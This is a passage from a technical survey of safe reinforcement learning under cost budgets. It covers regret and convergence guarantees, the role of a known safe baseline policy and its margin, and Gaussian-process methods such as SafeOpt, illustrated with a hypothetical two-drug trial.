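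During its opening phase, an algorithm with a √K guarantee has the same regret as a learner that never explores. The guarantee still holds because the length of this phase enters the bound through a term that does not grow with K, apart from logarithmic factors. Two algorithms with bounds of the same order in K can therefore behave very differently for as long as anyone is likely to run them.

When Bura and colleagues varied the baseline, the less cautious ones led to somewhat lower regret. This result also differs from what the bound suggests, because the bound rises as the margin d shrinks and so favors a more cautious baseline. The likely reason for the lower regret is that a baseline closer to the budget also earns more reward, so each episode of the opening phase adds less regret.

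## What sublinear regret says about convergence to an optimal policy

A regret bound of order √K means that Reg(K)/K, the average loss per episode, tends to zero as K grows. This establishes part of the claim that the learner converges to an optimal policy, and more of it when every episode is safe, but it does not show that the learner's current policy ever settles.

### From a total to an average

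Suppose the bound is Reg(K) ≤ 5√K. After 10,000 episodes the regret is at most 500, or 0.05 per episode on average. After a million episodes it is at most 5,000, or 0.005 per episode on average.

Suppose we pick one of the K policies uniformly at random and play it. The expected reward is the average of the K policies' expected rewards, which is exactly Reg(K)/K below that of the best safe policy. After a million episodes, this gap is at most 0.005.

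With zero violation, the regret also limits how many episodes can have a large gap V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π_k). Every π_k is safe, and no safe policy earns more than π⋆, so no gap is negative. If N episodes have a gap above ε, they add more than Nε to the regret, so N is at most Reg(K)/ε. For ε = 0.1, this limit is half of the episodes after 10,000 episodes and 5% after a million. For ε = 0.01, it falls to 5% only after 100 million episodes.

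The mixture is safe too, as is every policy that the draw could select.

Both arguments require the learner to be safe in every episode. A learner that alternates between B and F in the drug trial has gaps of 0.35 and −0.35, so its regret is zero after any even number of episodes. The formula Reg(K)/ε would then imply that no episode has a gap above 0.1, but half of them do. The mixture of its policies meets the budget on average, but half of the draws select F, which exceeds the budget with a cost of 0.6. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) criticise mixtures for this reason in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, and also because the learner has to store every policy it has played.

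In the trial, one could avoid the storage by averaging the shares of F, which gives a single policy with the same expected reward and cost. But in problems with many steps, averaging the action probabilities in each state changes how often the learner reaches the other states, so the result may perform quite differently from the mixture. Tran and colleagues describe a similar problem for policies defined by a fixed set of parameters. The average of several such policies is generally not a policy of the same form, and averaging their parameters gives a policy without the mixture's guarantees.

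### A learner that never settles

A learner could know the best safe policy in the trial and still play B, which is also safe, in every episode whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). It plays the best safe policy in all other episodes. The first K episodes contain at most √K squares, so its regret is at most 0.35√K, well within the bound of 5√K. But there are infinitely many squares, so the learner never stops returning to B. A run of a million episodes ends on B, because a million is 1,000 squared. The average regret over that run is 0.00035, but the final policy is 0.35 short of the optimum.

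Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) prove a general version in *Unifying PAC and Regret*. For any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly, some learner satisfies the bound on some problem and still makes infinitely many mistakes, because it delays each mistake until the bound has risen enough to cover it. If the gaps are non-negative, a bound that stayed below a fixed number forever would force them to zero, but no algorithm can guarantee such a bound on every problem.

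UCRL2 and UCBVI, two well-known optimistic algorithms for problems without a budget, do something similar. Dann and colleagues point out that both use confidence radii of about √(log(k)/n), where k is the number of episodes so far and n is the number of times the learner has tried the action. While an action goes untried, its radius slowly widens as k grows, until the learner tries it again. If the learner retries an action whenever its radius exceeds 0.5, then n grows like 4 log k, and a retry happens each time k has grown by about 28%.

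The regret proof for safe learning leaves the same possibility open, because it bounds only the sum of the learner's uncertainties over the run. A late episode can still have a large uncertainty if the learner picks something it has rarely tried. In the two-drug trial, the mixing rule prevents this, since every policy includes some F and the share of F approaches one half. A learner with a regret bound may well converge, but proving that it does requires a separate argument.

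The limit of Reg(K)/K also does not always describe a single learner over time. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*, observe that earlier algorithms for unknown CMDPs, including OptPess-LP and DOPE, require K to be fixed in advance. For these algorithms, saying that Reg(K)/K tends to zero compares different learners, such as one set up for 10,000 episodes and another for a million. A common way to run such an algorithm indefinitely is to restart it with K doubled each time. If each restart discards the old data, the learner keeps returning to its baseline forever, though less and less often, much like the learner that plays B on the perfect squares.

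### Judging only the policy returned

Simple regret is the reward gap of the one policy that the learner returns after training. If the learner picks that policy uniformly at random from the K policies it played, the expected gap is Reg(K)/K, so a bound on cumulative regret also gives a bound on simple regret. The converse does not hold, because simple regret does not count the reward lost during learning.

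Suppose a learner gives F to 27.8% of patients, the share that is safe whatever F's cost, throughout a trial of 10,000 patients. It loses 0.156 per patient, or about 1,556 in total, and the total grows in proportion to K. It also collects about 2,780 observations of F, enough to estimate F's cost to within 0.026 with 95% confidence. If the measured average cost is 0.6, the learner can return a policy that gives F to 47.5% of patients, with a simple regret of only 0.017.

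This design would be reasonable if the 10,000 patients were simulated. In a real trial, every patient would receive a worse treatment than the one the data would soon have identified. A learner could also have low simple regret after giving F to everyone, because simple regret does not limit harm during learning.

### Limiting the number of mistakes for ever

Let N_ε be the number of episodes, over an endless run, in which the policy's gap exceeds ε. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC ("probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least 1−δ, N_ε stays below a limit that is polynomial in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the size of the problem. The designer chooses ε beforehand. A PAC learner may still have a gap of ε/2 in every episode, and many PAC algorithms do stop improving once they have found a policy within ε of optimal.

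Dann and colleagues close this loophole by requiring the limits to hold for all ε at once:

P( N_ε ≤ F(1/ε, log(1/δ)) for all ε > 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where F also depends on the numbers of states, actions and steps. They call this Uniform-PAC. It implies convergence, because for every ε only finitely many episodes have a larger gap, so one of them must be the last. The perfect-square learner fails the test, since it exceeds any ε below 0.35 infinitely often.

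Under Uniform-PAC, the limit on the number of episodes with a gap above 0.1 is the same however long the run lasts, whereas the limit implied by a regret bound can grow with the run. If Reg(K) ≤ 5√K and the policies are safe, for example, the regret bound limits the number of these episodes to 5,000 in a run of 10,000 episodes and 50,000 in a run of a million.

A Uniform-PAC guarantee also yields a regret bound. Suppose N_ε is at most C/ε² for every ε. If the gaps are non-negative, the regret over the first K episodes equals the area under the graph of N_ε against ε, where N_ε counts only those episodes. This count is also at most K, so the regret is at most the area under the smaller of K and C/ε². That area is 2√(CK), which gives the usual √K rate.

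To obtain the guarantee, Dann and colleagues designed UBEV, an algorithm whose confidence radius shrinks like √(log log n / n), where n is the number of times the action has been observed. The radius does not depend on the length of the run, so neglecting an action does not widen its interval. In simulations with up to 200 states, UBEV also learned much faster than a version of UCBVI that differs mainly in its radius.

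Dann and colleagues prove that an algorithm with this kind of convergence, meaning a finite limit on N_ε for small enough ε, cannot also have sublinear expected regret on every problem. A learner that eventually stops trying an action may have abandoned the best one after an unlucky sample. The error probability δ allows for such runs, but their regret grows linearly, and expected regret includes them. UCRL2 and UCBVI guard against this mistake by retrying actions indefinitely.

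Uniform-PAC limits the number of bad episodes but not when they happen. If N_ε is at most 100/ε², the learner may play policies with a gap above 0.3 in 1,111 episodes, and all of them could come after the billionth episode. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, consider this unacceptable in clinical trials, where patients should receive better treatment as evidence accumulates. Their stronger criterion bounds the gap in every episode k by a function of k, which at best shrinks as 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors. Algorithms that permanently eliminate inferior actions can achieve this rate, but optimistic algorithms cannot, even if they are Uniform-PAC, because they may return to a poor action late in the run.

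For problems with a budget, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues count violations above ε as well as reward gaps above ε. Their algorithm UOpt-RPGPD, a primal-dual method whose regularisation weakens over the run, was the first with a Uniform-PAC guarantee for an unknown CMDP. Both counts are at most of order ε^(−7). For the two-drug trial with ε = 0.1, this bound is about 650 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee also allows infinitely many violations if their size shrinks to zero.

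### Guarantees about the current policy

Müller and colleagues define last-iterate convergence for a CMDP as the current policy's reward gap and excess cost both tending to zero. The plain primal-dual method can violate both conditions because it oscillates.

Researchers use "last-iterate convergence" for two different claims. The literal one is that a single run gets arbitrarily close to the optimum, as UOpt-RPGPD does. The weaker one is that the policy at the end of the run is within ε of the optimum, where the designer chooses ε in advance and sets the algorithm's parameters to match. Running longer with the same parameters would not remove the remaining error, because constant regularisation leaves a constant bias. The difference between these claims may explain why Müller and colleagues report last-iterate convergence for their online algorithm while Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues list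 it as having none.

In September 2026, Tran and colleagues reduced the number of episodes in this second kind of guarantee from order ε^(−14), which follows from the analysis of Müller and colleagues, to order ε^(−6). Halving the error now multiplies the bound by 64 instead of 16,384. Most of the gain comes from a better estimate of the bias, which is an excess cost equal to τ, the strength of the regularisation, times the Lagrange multiplier on the cost. The older proof needed a cap on the multiplier that grew like 1/ε, so τ had to be of order ε². Tran and colleagues prove that a fixed cap is enough (about 13.5 in the trial, where the multiplier is about 1.4), so τ can be of order ε. The larger τ speeds up damping, which saves many episodes.

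According to Tran and colleagues' comparison, FlexDOME had already reached ε^(−6) for unknown CMDPs, and UOpt-RPGPD had reached ε^(−7). Their advance is to reach ε^(−6) without estimating transition probabilities, and to extend the guarantee to problems where states are described by features instead of listed. This rate depends on reusing all earlier data, and the bound is ε^(−10) if the learner evaluates each policy only on fresh episodes.

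The best known lower bound is ε^(−2), so a wide gap remains. For the trial and an error of order 0.1, Tran and colleagues' formula gives about 49 billion patients, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Lu and colleagues obtained better exponents in October 2026, but they count evaluations of the policy gradient (the direction in which to adjust the policy) and leave out the episodes a learner needs to explore an unknown environment. Their rate is ε^(−3.5) with one policy update per Lagrange multiplier update, and it approaches ε^(−2) with more policy updates.

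FlexDOME's guarantee is stricter about constraint violation. Zuo and colleagues show that, with parameters set for accuracy ε, the current policy eventually has a reward gap of order ε and no violation, because a safety margin of order ε absorbs the remaining errors. They state that this takes about ε^(−4) iterations, but Tran and colleagues list ε^(−6) episodes for the same algorithm. The larger figure is more plausible for an unknown environment, because FlexDOME's error from limited data shrinks only like k^(−1/6) and so takes about ε^(−6) episodes to fall to ε.

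None of these guarantees ensures that earlier episodes are safe, and FlexDOME can violate the budget as early as its second episode. Algorithms that keep every episode safe may also lack a last-iterate guarantee, as OptPess-LP and DOPE do in the comparison by Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues. In the same comparison, UOpt-RPGPD converges but may be unsafe during learning.

### How many episodes a good policy takes

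The sample complexity of an algorithm is the number of episodes it needs before it can return a policy of a given quality with probability at least 1−δ. Liu, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, derive it from cumulative bounds by returning the random mixture of all policies played. They consider two standards for the returned policy, which must in both cases be within ε of the optimal reward:

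| Standard | Expected cost allowed | Episodes needed, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed feasibility | b + ε | SAH³/ε² |
| Strict feasibility | b | SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) |

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and ρ is the Slater margin. For the trial with ε = 0.05, the formulas give 800 and 12,800 episodes. The relaxed standard would allow a policy with a cost of 0.40, which gives F to 60% of patients.

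The relaxed formula follows from the regret bound. The algorithm's regret is of order √(SAH³K), so the mixture's gap is of order √(SAH³/K), which falls to ε once K reaches SAH³/ε². The mixture's excess cost shrinks at the same rate.

To meet the strict standard, the learner aims for a cost of b − Δ, with Δ = ρε/(2H). This tightening loses at most HΔ/ρ = ε/2 of reward, because some mixture of the best safe policy and the lowest-cost policy meets the tighter limit with no greater loss. But the average error in cost must now be smaller than Δ rather than ε. Reducing the permitted error by a factor of 2H/ρ takes about 4H²/ρ² times as many episodes, which explains the extra H²/ρ² in the table.

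Both results match known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors. The relaxed formula matches the lower bound for problems with no budget, so adding a budget that the learner may slightly exceed makes the problem almost no harder. For the strict formula, the matching lower bound applies even to a learner with a generative model, a simulator that lets it sample any action in any state. Liu, Li and Yang note that an online learner could not do better, because running it in the simulator would then contradict the bound.

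Strict feasibility applies only to the returned mixture, so it doesn't guarantee zero violation during learning. The algorithm uses optimistic cost estimates as it learns, and the proof bounds only the weak total of violations. In the trial, even the equal mixture of B and F would be strictly feasible.

A learner with zero violation can also return its mixture, and every policy drawn from it is safe. The leading term of the regret bound for DOPE+ converts to S²AH⁵/(d²ε²) episodes, which is S times the strict formula if the baseline margin d equals ρ. In the earlier example with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and a margin of 2.5, an accuracy of 0.5 takes about 13 million episodes, compared with 1.3 million under the strict formula, before counting the terms that do not grow with K. Part of this factor of S may come from the proof rather than from safety, since even without a budget the regret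 bound for DOPE+ would be a factor of √S above the best possible.

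## The safe starting policy: why it is needed and what its margin costs

Every zero-violation algorithm described so far starts from a policy that its designer already knows to be safe. A short argument shows that no such algorithm can do without one. The size of this policy's safety margin affects how quickly the learner can explore, and recent results show how much of the resulting slowdown is unavoidable.

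### Why no algorithm can do without a known safe policy

Suppose doctors must give each patient one of two new drugs, M or N, and know only that one causes a reaction in every patient and the other in none. The safety budget is 0.35, so a safe policy gives the harmful drug to at most 35% of patients. The two drugs' shares add up to 100%, so every policy gives at least one drug to more than 35% of patients and is unsafe if that drug is the harmful one. Before the first patient, the doctors have no data on which drug is harmful, so they cannot choose a first policy that is guaranteed to be safe.

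Choosing the first policy at random does not help. Whichever policy the learner draws is unsafe in at least one case, so the learner's failure probabilities in the two cases add up to at least 1, and one of them is at least 50%. Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee zero violation in both cases with an error probability below 50%. Assuming that a strictly safe policy exists does not help either, because each case already has one with a margin of 0.35.

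With a budget of 0.5, the doctors could start with an even split between M and N, which would be safe in both cases. The learner needs to know a safe policy, meaning one that is safe in every environment it cannot rule out. Pacchiano and colleagues (2024) call this knowledge "absolutely necessary" when the constraint applies from the first round. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Bernasconi and colleagues that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can be safe in every episode and also achieve sublinear regret, even in simple problems with one decision per episode.

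The known policy also has to be strictly safe. Suppose its cost exactly equals the budget of 0.35, and the only alternative is an untested drug that might harm everyone. Giving the new drug to even 1% of patients could exceed the budget. The learner gets no information about the new drug by repeating the known policy, so it can never try the drug.

### What kinds of prior knowledge are enough

The simplest assumption is that the learner knows a strictly safe policy and its exact cost. Pacchiano and colleagues give the example of a company's current strategy, since the company has records of how it performs. Stradi and colleagues point to "do-nothing" policies, which are often available, although doing nothing is not safe for a drone in flight. Robotics researchers can train a baseline in a simulator.

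Knowing an upper limit on the baseline's cost is also enough. The margin d is then calculated from that limit, so it may be smaller than the true margin. If the learner knows from the records only that drug B causes reactions in at most 34% of patients, d is 0.01, although the true margin is 0.25.

If the learner knows that a policy is strictly safe but not by how much, it can play that policy until it has a good estimate of the margin. In 2020, Pacchiano and colleagues proposed continuing until the learner has a cautious estimate that is at least half the true margin. By Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05, about 470 patients are enough for drug B. For a drug whose true reaction rate is 34%, the number rises to about 295,000, because the estimate has to be accurate to within 0.0025. Checking the estimate repeatedly requires somewhat more data in both cases. Liu and colleagues, as well as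 Kitamura and colleagues, note that their algorithms can also work without a known margin.

A known limit on how fast cost can rise may replace a tested policy. Pacchiano and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier method for linear bandits that starts with a zero-cost action and a limit on the cost weights. Every action close enough to the zero-cost action is then safe. For example, if each milligram of a drug adds at most 0.01 to the risk of a reaction, any dose up to 35 mg meets a budget of 0.35.

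### Learning when no safe policy is known

Without a known safe policy, a learner can still limit the total violation. The table shows how the guarantee improves with the learner's knowledge.

| What the learner knows at the start | Algorithm | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Some safe policy exists | SV-OPS | Strong violation of order √K |
| Some policy has a cost of c₀, which is below b | OptPess-PrimalDual | Weak violation below a constant |
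| Some strictly safe policy exists | CV-OPS | Strong violation below a constant |
| A particular strictly safe policy and a limit on its cost | S-OPS | Zero violation |

SV-OPS, by Stradi and colleagues, always plays the candidate policy that S-OPS would mix with its baseline. The candidate stays within the budget only under optimistic cost estimates, so it may be unsafe, but its excess cost shrinks as the estimates improve.

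OptPess-PrimalDual, by Liu and colleagues, is a primal-dual method that aims below the budget by a margin that shrinks roughly like 1/√k. Unusually, the learner must know that a policy with a certain cost exists, say 0.1, but doesn't need to know which policy it is.

Summing the updates to the Lagrange multiplier shows that the weak violation is at most the total error in the cost estimates, plus the final multiplier, minus the sum of the margins. The errors add up to at most about 8G√K and the margins to about 10G√K, where G depends only weakly on K. As K grows, the difference of 2G√K eventually exceeds the final multiplier, so the weak violation is bounded by a constant.

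The weak violation can stay below that constant even when there is a great deal of harm, because safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. The algorithm chooses its policy by dynamic programming, which picks a single action in each state, so every episode in the drug trial uses either B or F. The theorem guarantees both sublinear regret and a bounded weak violation, which is possible only if F's share of the episodes approaches one half. About half of all episodes then have a cost of 0.6. In a trial with a million patients, the strong violation would be about 125,000.

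CV-OPS gives a constant bound on the strong violation. It first searches for a safe policy, ignoring reward. During the search, one learning algorithm picks policies with low cost, and another puts more weight on whichever constraint those policies violate most. The search ends when the total observed slack is clearly larger than the possible errors. This has to happen eventually, because the best attainable slack grows like ρt over t episodes, while the errors grow roughly like √t.

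The learner then uses a random mixture of the policies it has played as its baseline. Stradi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner's estimate of this baseline's margin is at least ρ/2 and no larger than the true margin. From then on the learner runs S-OPS, so all the violations occur in the search phase, which lasts at most on the order of 1/ρ⁴ episodes.

These constants make the search long in the drug trial. Even if the learner gave B to every patient, the slack would take about 6,100 patients to exceed just one of the error terms in the stopping rule. Nothing prevents the learner from playing unsafe policies during the search, so the first patients bear all the risk. After the search, regret grows like √K, compared with K^(5/6) in the bound for FlexDOME.

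### Why a small margin slows exploration

A known baseline prevents these early violations, but if its margin is small, the learner can rarely try anything else. Under the mixing rule of S-OPS, B's margin of 0.25 allowed the learner to give the untested drug to 27.8% of patients at the start of the trial. A baseline with a cost of 0.34 has a margin of only 0.01, which allows 1.5%, or about one patient in 66. The learner would then need about 18 times as many patients to collect as much data on the new drug.

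For problems with one decision per episode, Pacchiano and colleagues proved a regret bound in 2020 proportional to √K/d, where d is the baseline's margin. In 2024, they refined the factor 1/d to (1 − r₀)/d, where r₀ is the baseline's reward and 1 is the highest possible reward. If the baseline already earns close to 1, the learner loses little by playing it, even if exploration is slow. Drug B has a reward of 0.2 and a margin of 0.25, so its ratio is 0.8/0.25 = 3.2. A baseline with a reward of 0.5 and a margin of 0.01 earns more than B, but its ratio is 50 because its margin is much smaller.

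### A better bound for S-OPS

Stradi and colleagues originally proved a regret bound for S-OPS that grows like √K/d² when d is below 1. With K = 1 million episodes and a margin of d = 0.01, this is 10 million. Regret cannot exceed one million in a problem with one decision per episode, so the bound is useless there. In October 2026, Zuo and Stradi showed that the same algorithm, with slightly different settings, has regret of order √K/d, which is 100,000 in this example.

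Their improvement comes from a more careful use of the mixing rule. If λ is the probability of playing the baseline and w is the upper bound on the candidate's cost, rearranging the rule gives

λd = (1 − λ)(w − b).

The regret from playing the baseline is at most H times the sum of the λ values, and so at most H/d times the sum of (1 − λ)(w − b). Since the candidate fits the budget under optimistic estimates, w − b is at most the uncertainty about its cost. Multiplying that uncertainty by 1 − λ, the probability that the learner plays the candidate, gives the average uncertainty in the policies the learner collects data from. The sum of these averages grows only like √K, as in other regret proofs.

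The older proof dropped the factor 1 − λ. It compensated later by using the fact that the learner plays the candidate with probability at least d/H, which added another factor of H/d to the bound.

Both results hold even if the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, as long as the costs come from a fixed distribution. Regret is then the gap between the learner's total reward and that of the single safe policy that would have earned the most over the whole run.

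### MA-OPS: using the baseline to find a better one

The baseline margin d can be much smaller than the Slater margin ρ, the largest margin of any policy. Suppose the doctors' only proven drug causes reactions in 34% of patients, while an untested drug causes them in 22.5%. Then d is 0.01 and ρ is 0.125. A learner that could safely identify the second drug would have much more room to explore.

Zuo and Stradi designed MA-OPS (Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search) to do this. Like CV-OPS, it first searches for a policy with a large margin and then runs S-OPS with that policy as the baseline. Because it starts with a known safe policy, it can keep every episode of the search safe. After an initial exploratory episode, it repeats these steps:

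1. Find the policy with the largest margin under optimistic estimates of costs and transitions. Call this optimistic margin ρ_high. It is at least the true ρ when the confidence event holds.
2. If d is at least half of ρ_high, keep the original baseline and stop.
3. Otherwise, compute the new policy's margin under pessimistic estimates, ρ_low. If this is at least half of ρ_high, make the new policy the baseline and stop.
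4. Otherwise, mix the new policy with the original baseline by the S-OPS rule. Play this mixture until the coin has selected the new policy once, then update the estimates.

The chosen baseline has a margin of at least ρ/2, whichever test ends the search. In the example, the margin is at least 0.0625, which raises the initial share of untested treatments from 1.5% to 8.8%. The learner can find this baseline without knowing ρ in advance.

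The search is short because the gap between ρ_high and ρ_low shrinks as data accumulate. While the search continues, this gap is more than ρ/2. Over n plays of the new policies, the gaps add up to at most about G√n, where G is again a factor that depends on the problem. Therefore nρ/2 is less than G√n, and n is less than 4G²/ρ².

Most episodes of the search use the original baseline. Under the mixing rule, the average wait before each play of a new policy is at most the current gap divided by d. The waits add up to at most about G√n/d, or 2G²/(dρ) at the largest possible n. Ignoring constants, the example needs 64 plays of new policies and 800 episodes on the baseline.

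After the search, S-OPS runs with a margin of at least ρ/2, so the total regret is

Õ(√K/ρ + 1/(dρ)).

The small margin d now affects only the term for the one-off search. Ignoring constants, for d = 0.01, ρ = 0.125 and K = 1,000,000, √K/d is 100,000, while the new bound is 8,000 + 800 = 8,800, where the 800 comes from the search.

In problems with many steps, the comparison also depends on the episode length H, because the leading term for MA-OPS has an extra factor of √H compared with DOPE+. It is therefore smaller only if ρ is more than √H times d. In the earlier example with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, suppose d is 0.2 and ρ is 2.5. The leading terms are then about 5,700√K for MA-OPS and 22,400√K for DOPE+. The terms that do not grow with K are about 400 million for MA-OPS and 5 billion for DOPE+, so both bounds are far too loose to predict a realistic run. Zuo and Stradi report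 no simulations of MA-OPS.

### Why every safe algorithm pays for its margins

Zuo and Stradi also prove that every algorithm with zero violation has regret of at least √K/ρ + 1/(dρ) on some problem, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The theorem holds for Slater margins up to 1/8, and problems with one decision, three actions and a budget of 0.5 are enough to prove it. Each half of the proof compares two environments that require different behaviour.

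The first half gives the term √K/ρ. The baseline and Drug Y each earn 0.5, and Y has the largest margin, ρ. Drug X earns 1 and costs either exactly 0.5, which is safe, or slightly more. The possible excess cost of X is 1/(8√K), or 0.000125 in a trial with a million patients. Even if every patient received X, chance would typically shift the average observed cost by about 0.0005, four times the excess the learner needs to detect.

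The learner therefore cannot reliably tell the two environments apart during the trial. If X exceeds the budget, a safe policy has to offset the excess by sometimes using another drug. With ρ = 0.125, at least one patient in about 1,000 must receive something other than X. Since the data look almost the same in both environments, the learner must usually take the same precaution when X is safe. In that case, each patient who doesn't receive X loses 0.5 of reward, for a total of about 500 over the trial. If ρ were 0.01, each use of Y would offset much less excess cost, and the total loss would be about 6,200.

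The second half gives the term 1/(dρ) and resembles the opening argument about drugs M and N. The baseline now has reward 0 and cost 0.5 − d. Both M and N have reward 1, but one has cost 0.5 − ρ and the other has cost 0.5 + 2ρ, and the learner is not told which. If it had this information, it could play the safer drug in every episode.

Until then, it needs a policy that is safe in both environments. Averaged over the two environments, each drug exceeds the budget by ρ/2, while the baseline stays below it by d. The two drugs' combined share can therefore be at most 2d/(ρ + 2d), which is 13.8% for d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.125.

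A single observation of M or N also gives limited evidence, of order ρ², because the drug's expected cost differs by 3ρ between the two environments and the evidence grows with the square of that difference. Since the share of M and N is at most about 2d/ρ, one safe episode gives evidence of order dρ, and the learner needs of order 1/(dρ) episodes to identify the safer drug. In the proof, d is at most ρ/4, so the baseline's share in each of these episodes is at least two thirds, and therefore so is the regret per episode.

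The theorem describes how regret must grow as the margins shrink, but its constants are too small to predict the regret of a particular trial. Its second half guarantees only that regret is at least 1/(1,152dρ), about 0.7 in the example.

### Can the margin disappear from the leading term?

In 2025, Kitamura and colleagues observed that the regret bounds of existing safe algorithms, including their own, grow like √K/d, and left open whether √K alone was possible. Zuo and Stradi's proof implies that it is not. Although their upper bound allows changing rewards, the rewards in both constructions are fixed and known, so the result applies to ordinary safe learning problems. If d equals ρ, every safe algorithm has regret of order √K/d on some problem. If ρ is larger, MA-OPS shows that the learner can replace d with ρ in the leading term, but it cannot remove the margin altogether.

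For problems with many steps, Kitamura and colleagues assume that the learner knows the cost of each action in each state and has to learn only the transitions. The lower bound still applies, because an action with an unknown cost can be replaced by one that leads, with unknown probability, to a state with a cost of 1.

An earlier theorem by Stradi and colleagues already implied the negative answer, since it also uses fixed rewards and proves a lower bound on regret of order √K/ρ. It covers every algorithm whose strong violation grows more slowly than √K, so even an algorithm with a constant violation bound cannot avoid the factor 1/ρ. OptCMDP avoids this factor, but its bound on strong violation is of order √K. Zuo and Stradi added the separate role of d, showing how much regret a poor baseline adds when a better one exists.

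The older lower bound for one-decision problems, by Pacchiano and colleagues, had left the question open. Its leading term, √K, does not depend on the margin, and it has a separate term of order (1 − r₀)/d². In the construction behind that second term, the baseline has the largest possible margin, so d equals ρ and the bound cannot distinguish 1/d² from 1/(dρ). When d is 0.01, both are 10,000 if no policy has a larger margin, but 1/(dρ) falls to 800 if the largest margin is 0.125.

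All these lower bounds apply to the hardest problems with a given margin, and some problems with small margins are easier. For example, if the budget in the original trial were 0.11, B would have a margin of 0.01, and √K/ρ would be 100,000 for a million patients. But the best safe policy could give F to only 2% of patients, so it would earn 0.014 more per patient than B. A learner that always played B would therefore have a regret of only 14,000.

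## Continuous dynamics: widening the set of policies known to be safe

The algorithms so far estimate a separate number for every action in every state, or one weight for each of a few known features. Neither approach suits a race car, whose position and speed take infinitely many values and which almost never returns to exactly the same state. A learner for such a system has to infer what will happen in new states from data on similar ones. The usual model of the environment is

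s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + noise,

where the state s_t and the action a_t are lists of numbers and f is an unknown, smooth function.

### Gaussian processes and information gain

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from noisy observations. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs should agree. For each state and action, the model then gives a prediction and a standard deviation σ_n, an estimate of the prediction's error that is small near the data and larger far from them.

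The confidence event now says that f is within β standard deviations of the prediction, for all inputs and all episodes at once. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use

β = B + √(2(Γ + 1 + log(q/δ))),

where q is the number of state variables. B is a known upper limit on how irregular f can be, as measured by a norm that belongs to the kernel. This limit takes over the role of the finite list of unknown numbers in the earlier proofs, since no union bound could cover infinitely many inputs one by one.

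Γ is the information gain, the most that n observations can reveal about f:

Γ = max ½ log det(I + M/σ²), over all choices of n inputs.

Here M is the matrix of kernel values between the inputs, and σ² is the variance of the noise. If σ² and the kernel value of any input with itself are both 1, the information gain from 10,000 observations depends on how the values of f are related. If f is constant, every observation measures the same number, and the information gain is ½ log(10,001), or 4.6. If the values of f at different inputs are unrelated, each new input adds ½ log 2, for a total of 3,466 over 10,000 different inputs. The more slowly Γ grows, the more each observation helps the learner predict the rest of the function.

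### Why the learner must test options that look poor

Suppose doctors are looking for the best dose of a drug, and the risk of a reaction must not exceed 0.35. They know that 10 mg is safe and that each extra milligram adds at most 0.01 to the risk. They do not know that the true risk is 0.006 per milligram. Assume that enough tests of a dose give an upper bound 0.05 above its true risk.

At 10 mg the upper bound is 0.11, which leaves 0.24 of the budget. That is enough to certify another 24 mg, so every dose up to 34 mg is safe. Tests at 34 mg give an upper bound of 0.254 and certify doses up to 43.6 mg. Tests at 43.6 mg extend the limit to 47.4 mg, and further rounds bring it ever closer to 50 mg.

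Now suppose the drug works fairly well at 15 mg, poorly around 34 mg and best at 43 mg. A learner that tests only those certified doses that might have the highest benefit soon stops testing 34 mg, so it never measures the risk there accurately enough to certify 43 mg, and it settles on 15 mg. Optimism about reward does not help, because the estimated benefit at 34 mg can be low with little uncertainty. Researchers use the term expansion for testing a dose like 34 mg because the result would certify other doses.

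Drug G caused a similar problem in the proof for OPLB-SP, and a larger reward bonus solved it. S-OPS avoided the problem with a coin toss, but that is less attractive for a robot because the robot would sometimes run an untested policy from start to finish.

### SafeOpt and the safe set it can reach

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that deliberately widens the set of inputs known to be safe. It optimises an unknown function, and the function's value must be above a safety threshold at every input it tests. Each episode involves only one decision, such as the choice of a dose or a controller's settings.

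SafeOpt tracks two groups of inputs certified as safe: potential maximisers, which might have the highest value given the confidence intervals, and potential expanders, which might allow more inputs to be certified if tested. It tests the most uncertain input in either group. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies a modified version to a quadrotor. This version checks whether an optimistic result at an input would lead the model to certify new ones, instead of using a known limit on how fast the function can change.

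*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves convergence using information gain. While the certified set stays the same, every test reduces the uncertainty about the same two groups. Because information gain is limited, the uncertainty must fall below the required accuracy after a finite number of tests. The set then grows, unless it cannot grow further at that accuracy.

"Optimal" here therefore means the best input "reachable under safety constraints", and Sui and colleagues prove convergence to that input. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the reachable set by starting from the known safe input and repeating the expansion step infinitely many times. In the dose example, this set ends at 50 mg because an error of 0.05 always remains, even though doses up to 58.3 mg are safe. A smaller error would bring the limit closer to 58.3 mg.

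More accurate measurements do not always let the learner reach the best safe policy. A car might be able to pass an obstacle safely on the left or on the right, while every path in between hits it. If the learner starts on the left and can certify only small changes, it never reaches the right-hand paths, even if they are faster. *GoSafe* (2021) presents a method for tuning robots and proves that it finds the global optimum, again on the condition that the optimum lies in the safely reachable set.

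### Berkenkamp and colleagues: keeping a pendulum upright

SafeOpt treats an episode as a single test and learns nothing from the individual steps. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) learns the dynamics instead. It also defines safety without a cost budget. A state is safe under a policy if the system stays under control and eventually returns to a target, such as a pendulum's upright position. These states form the policy's region of attraction.

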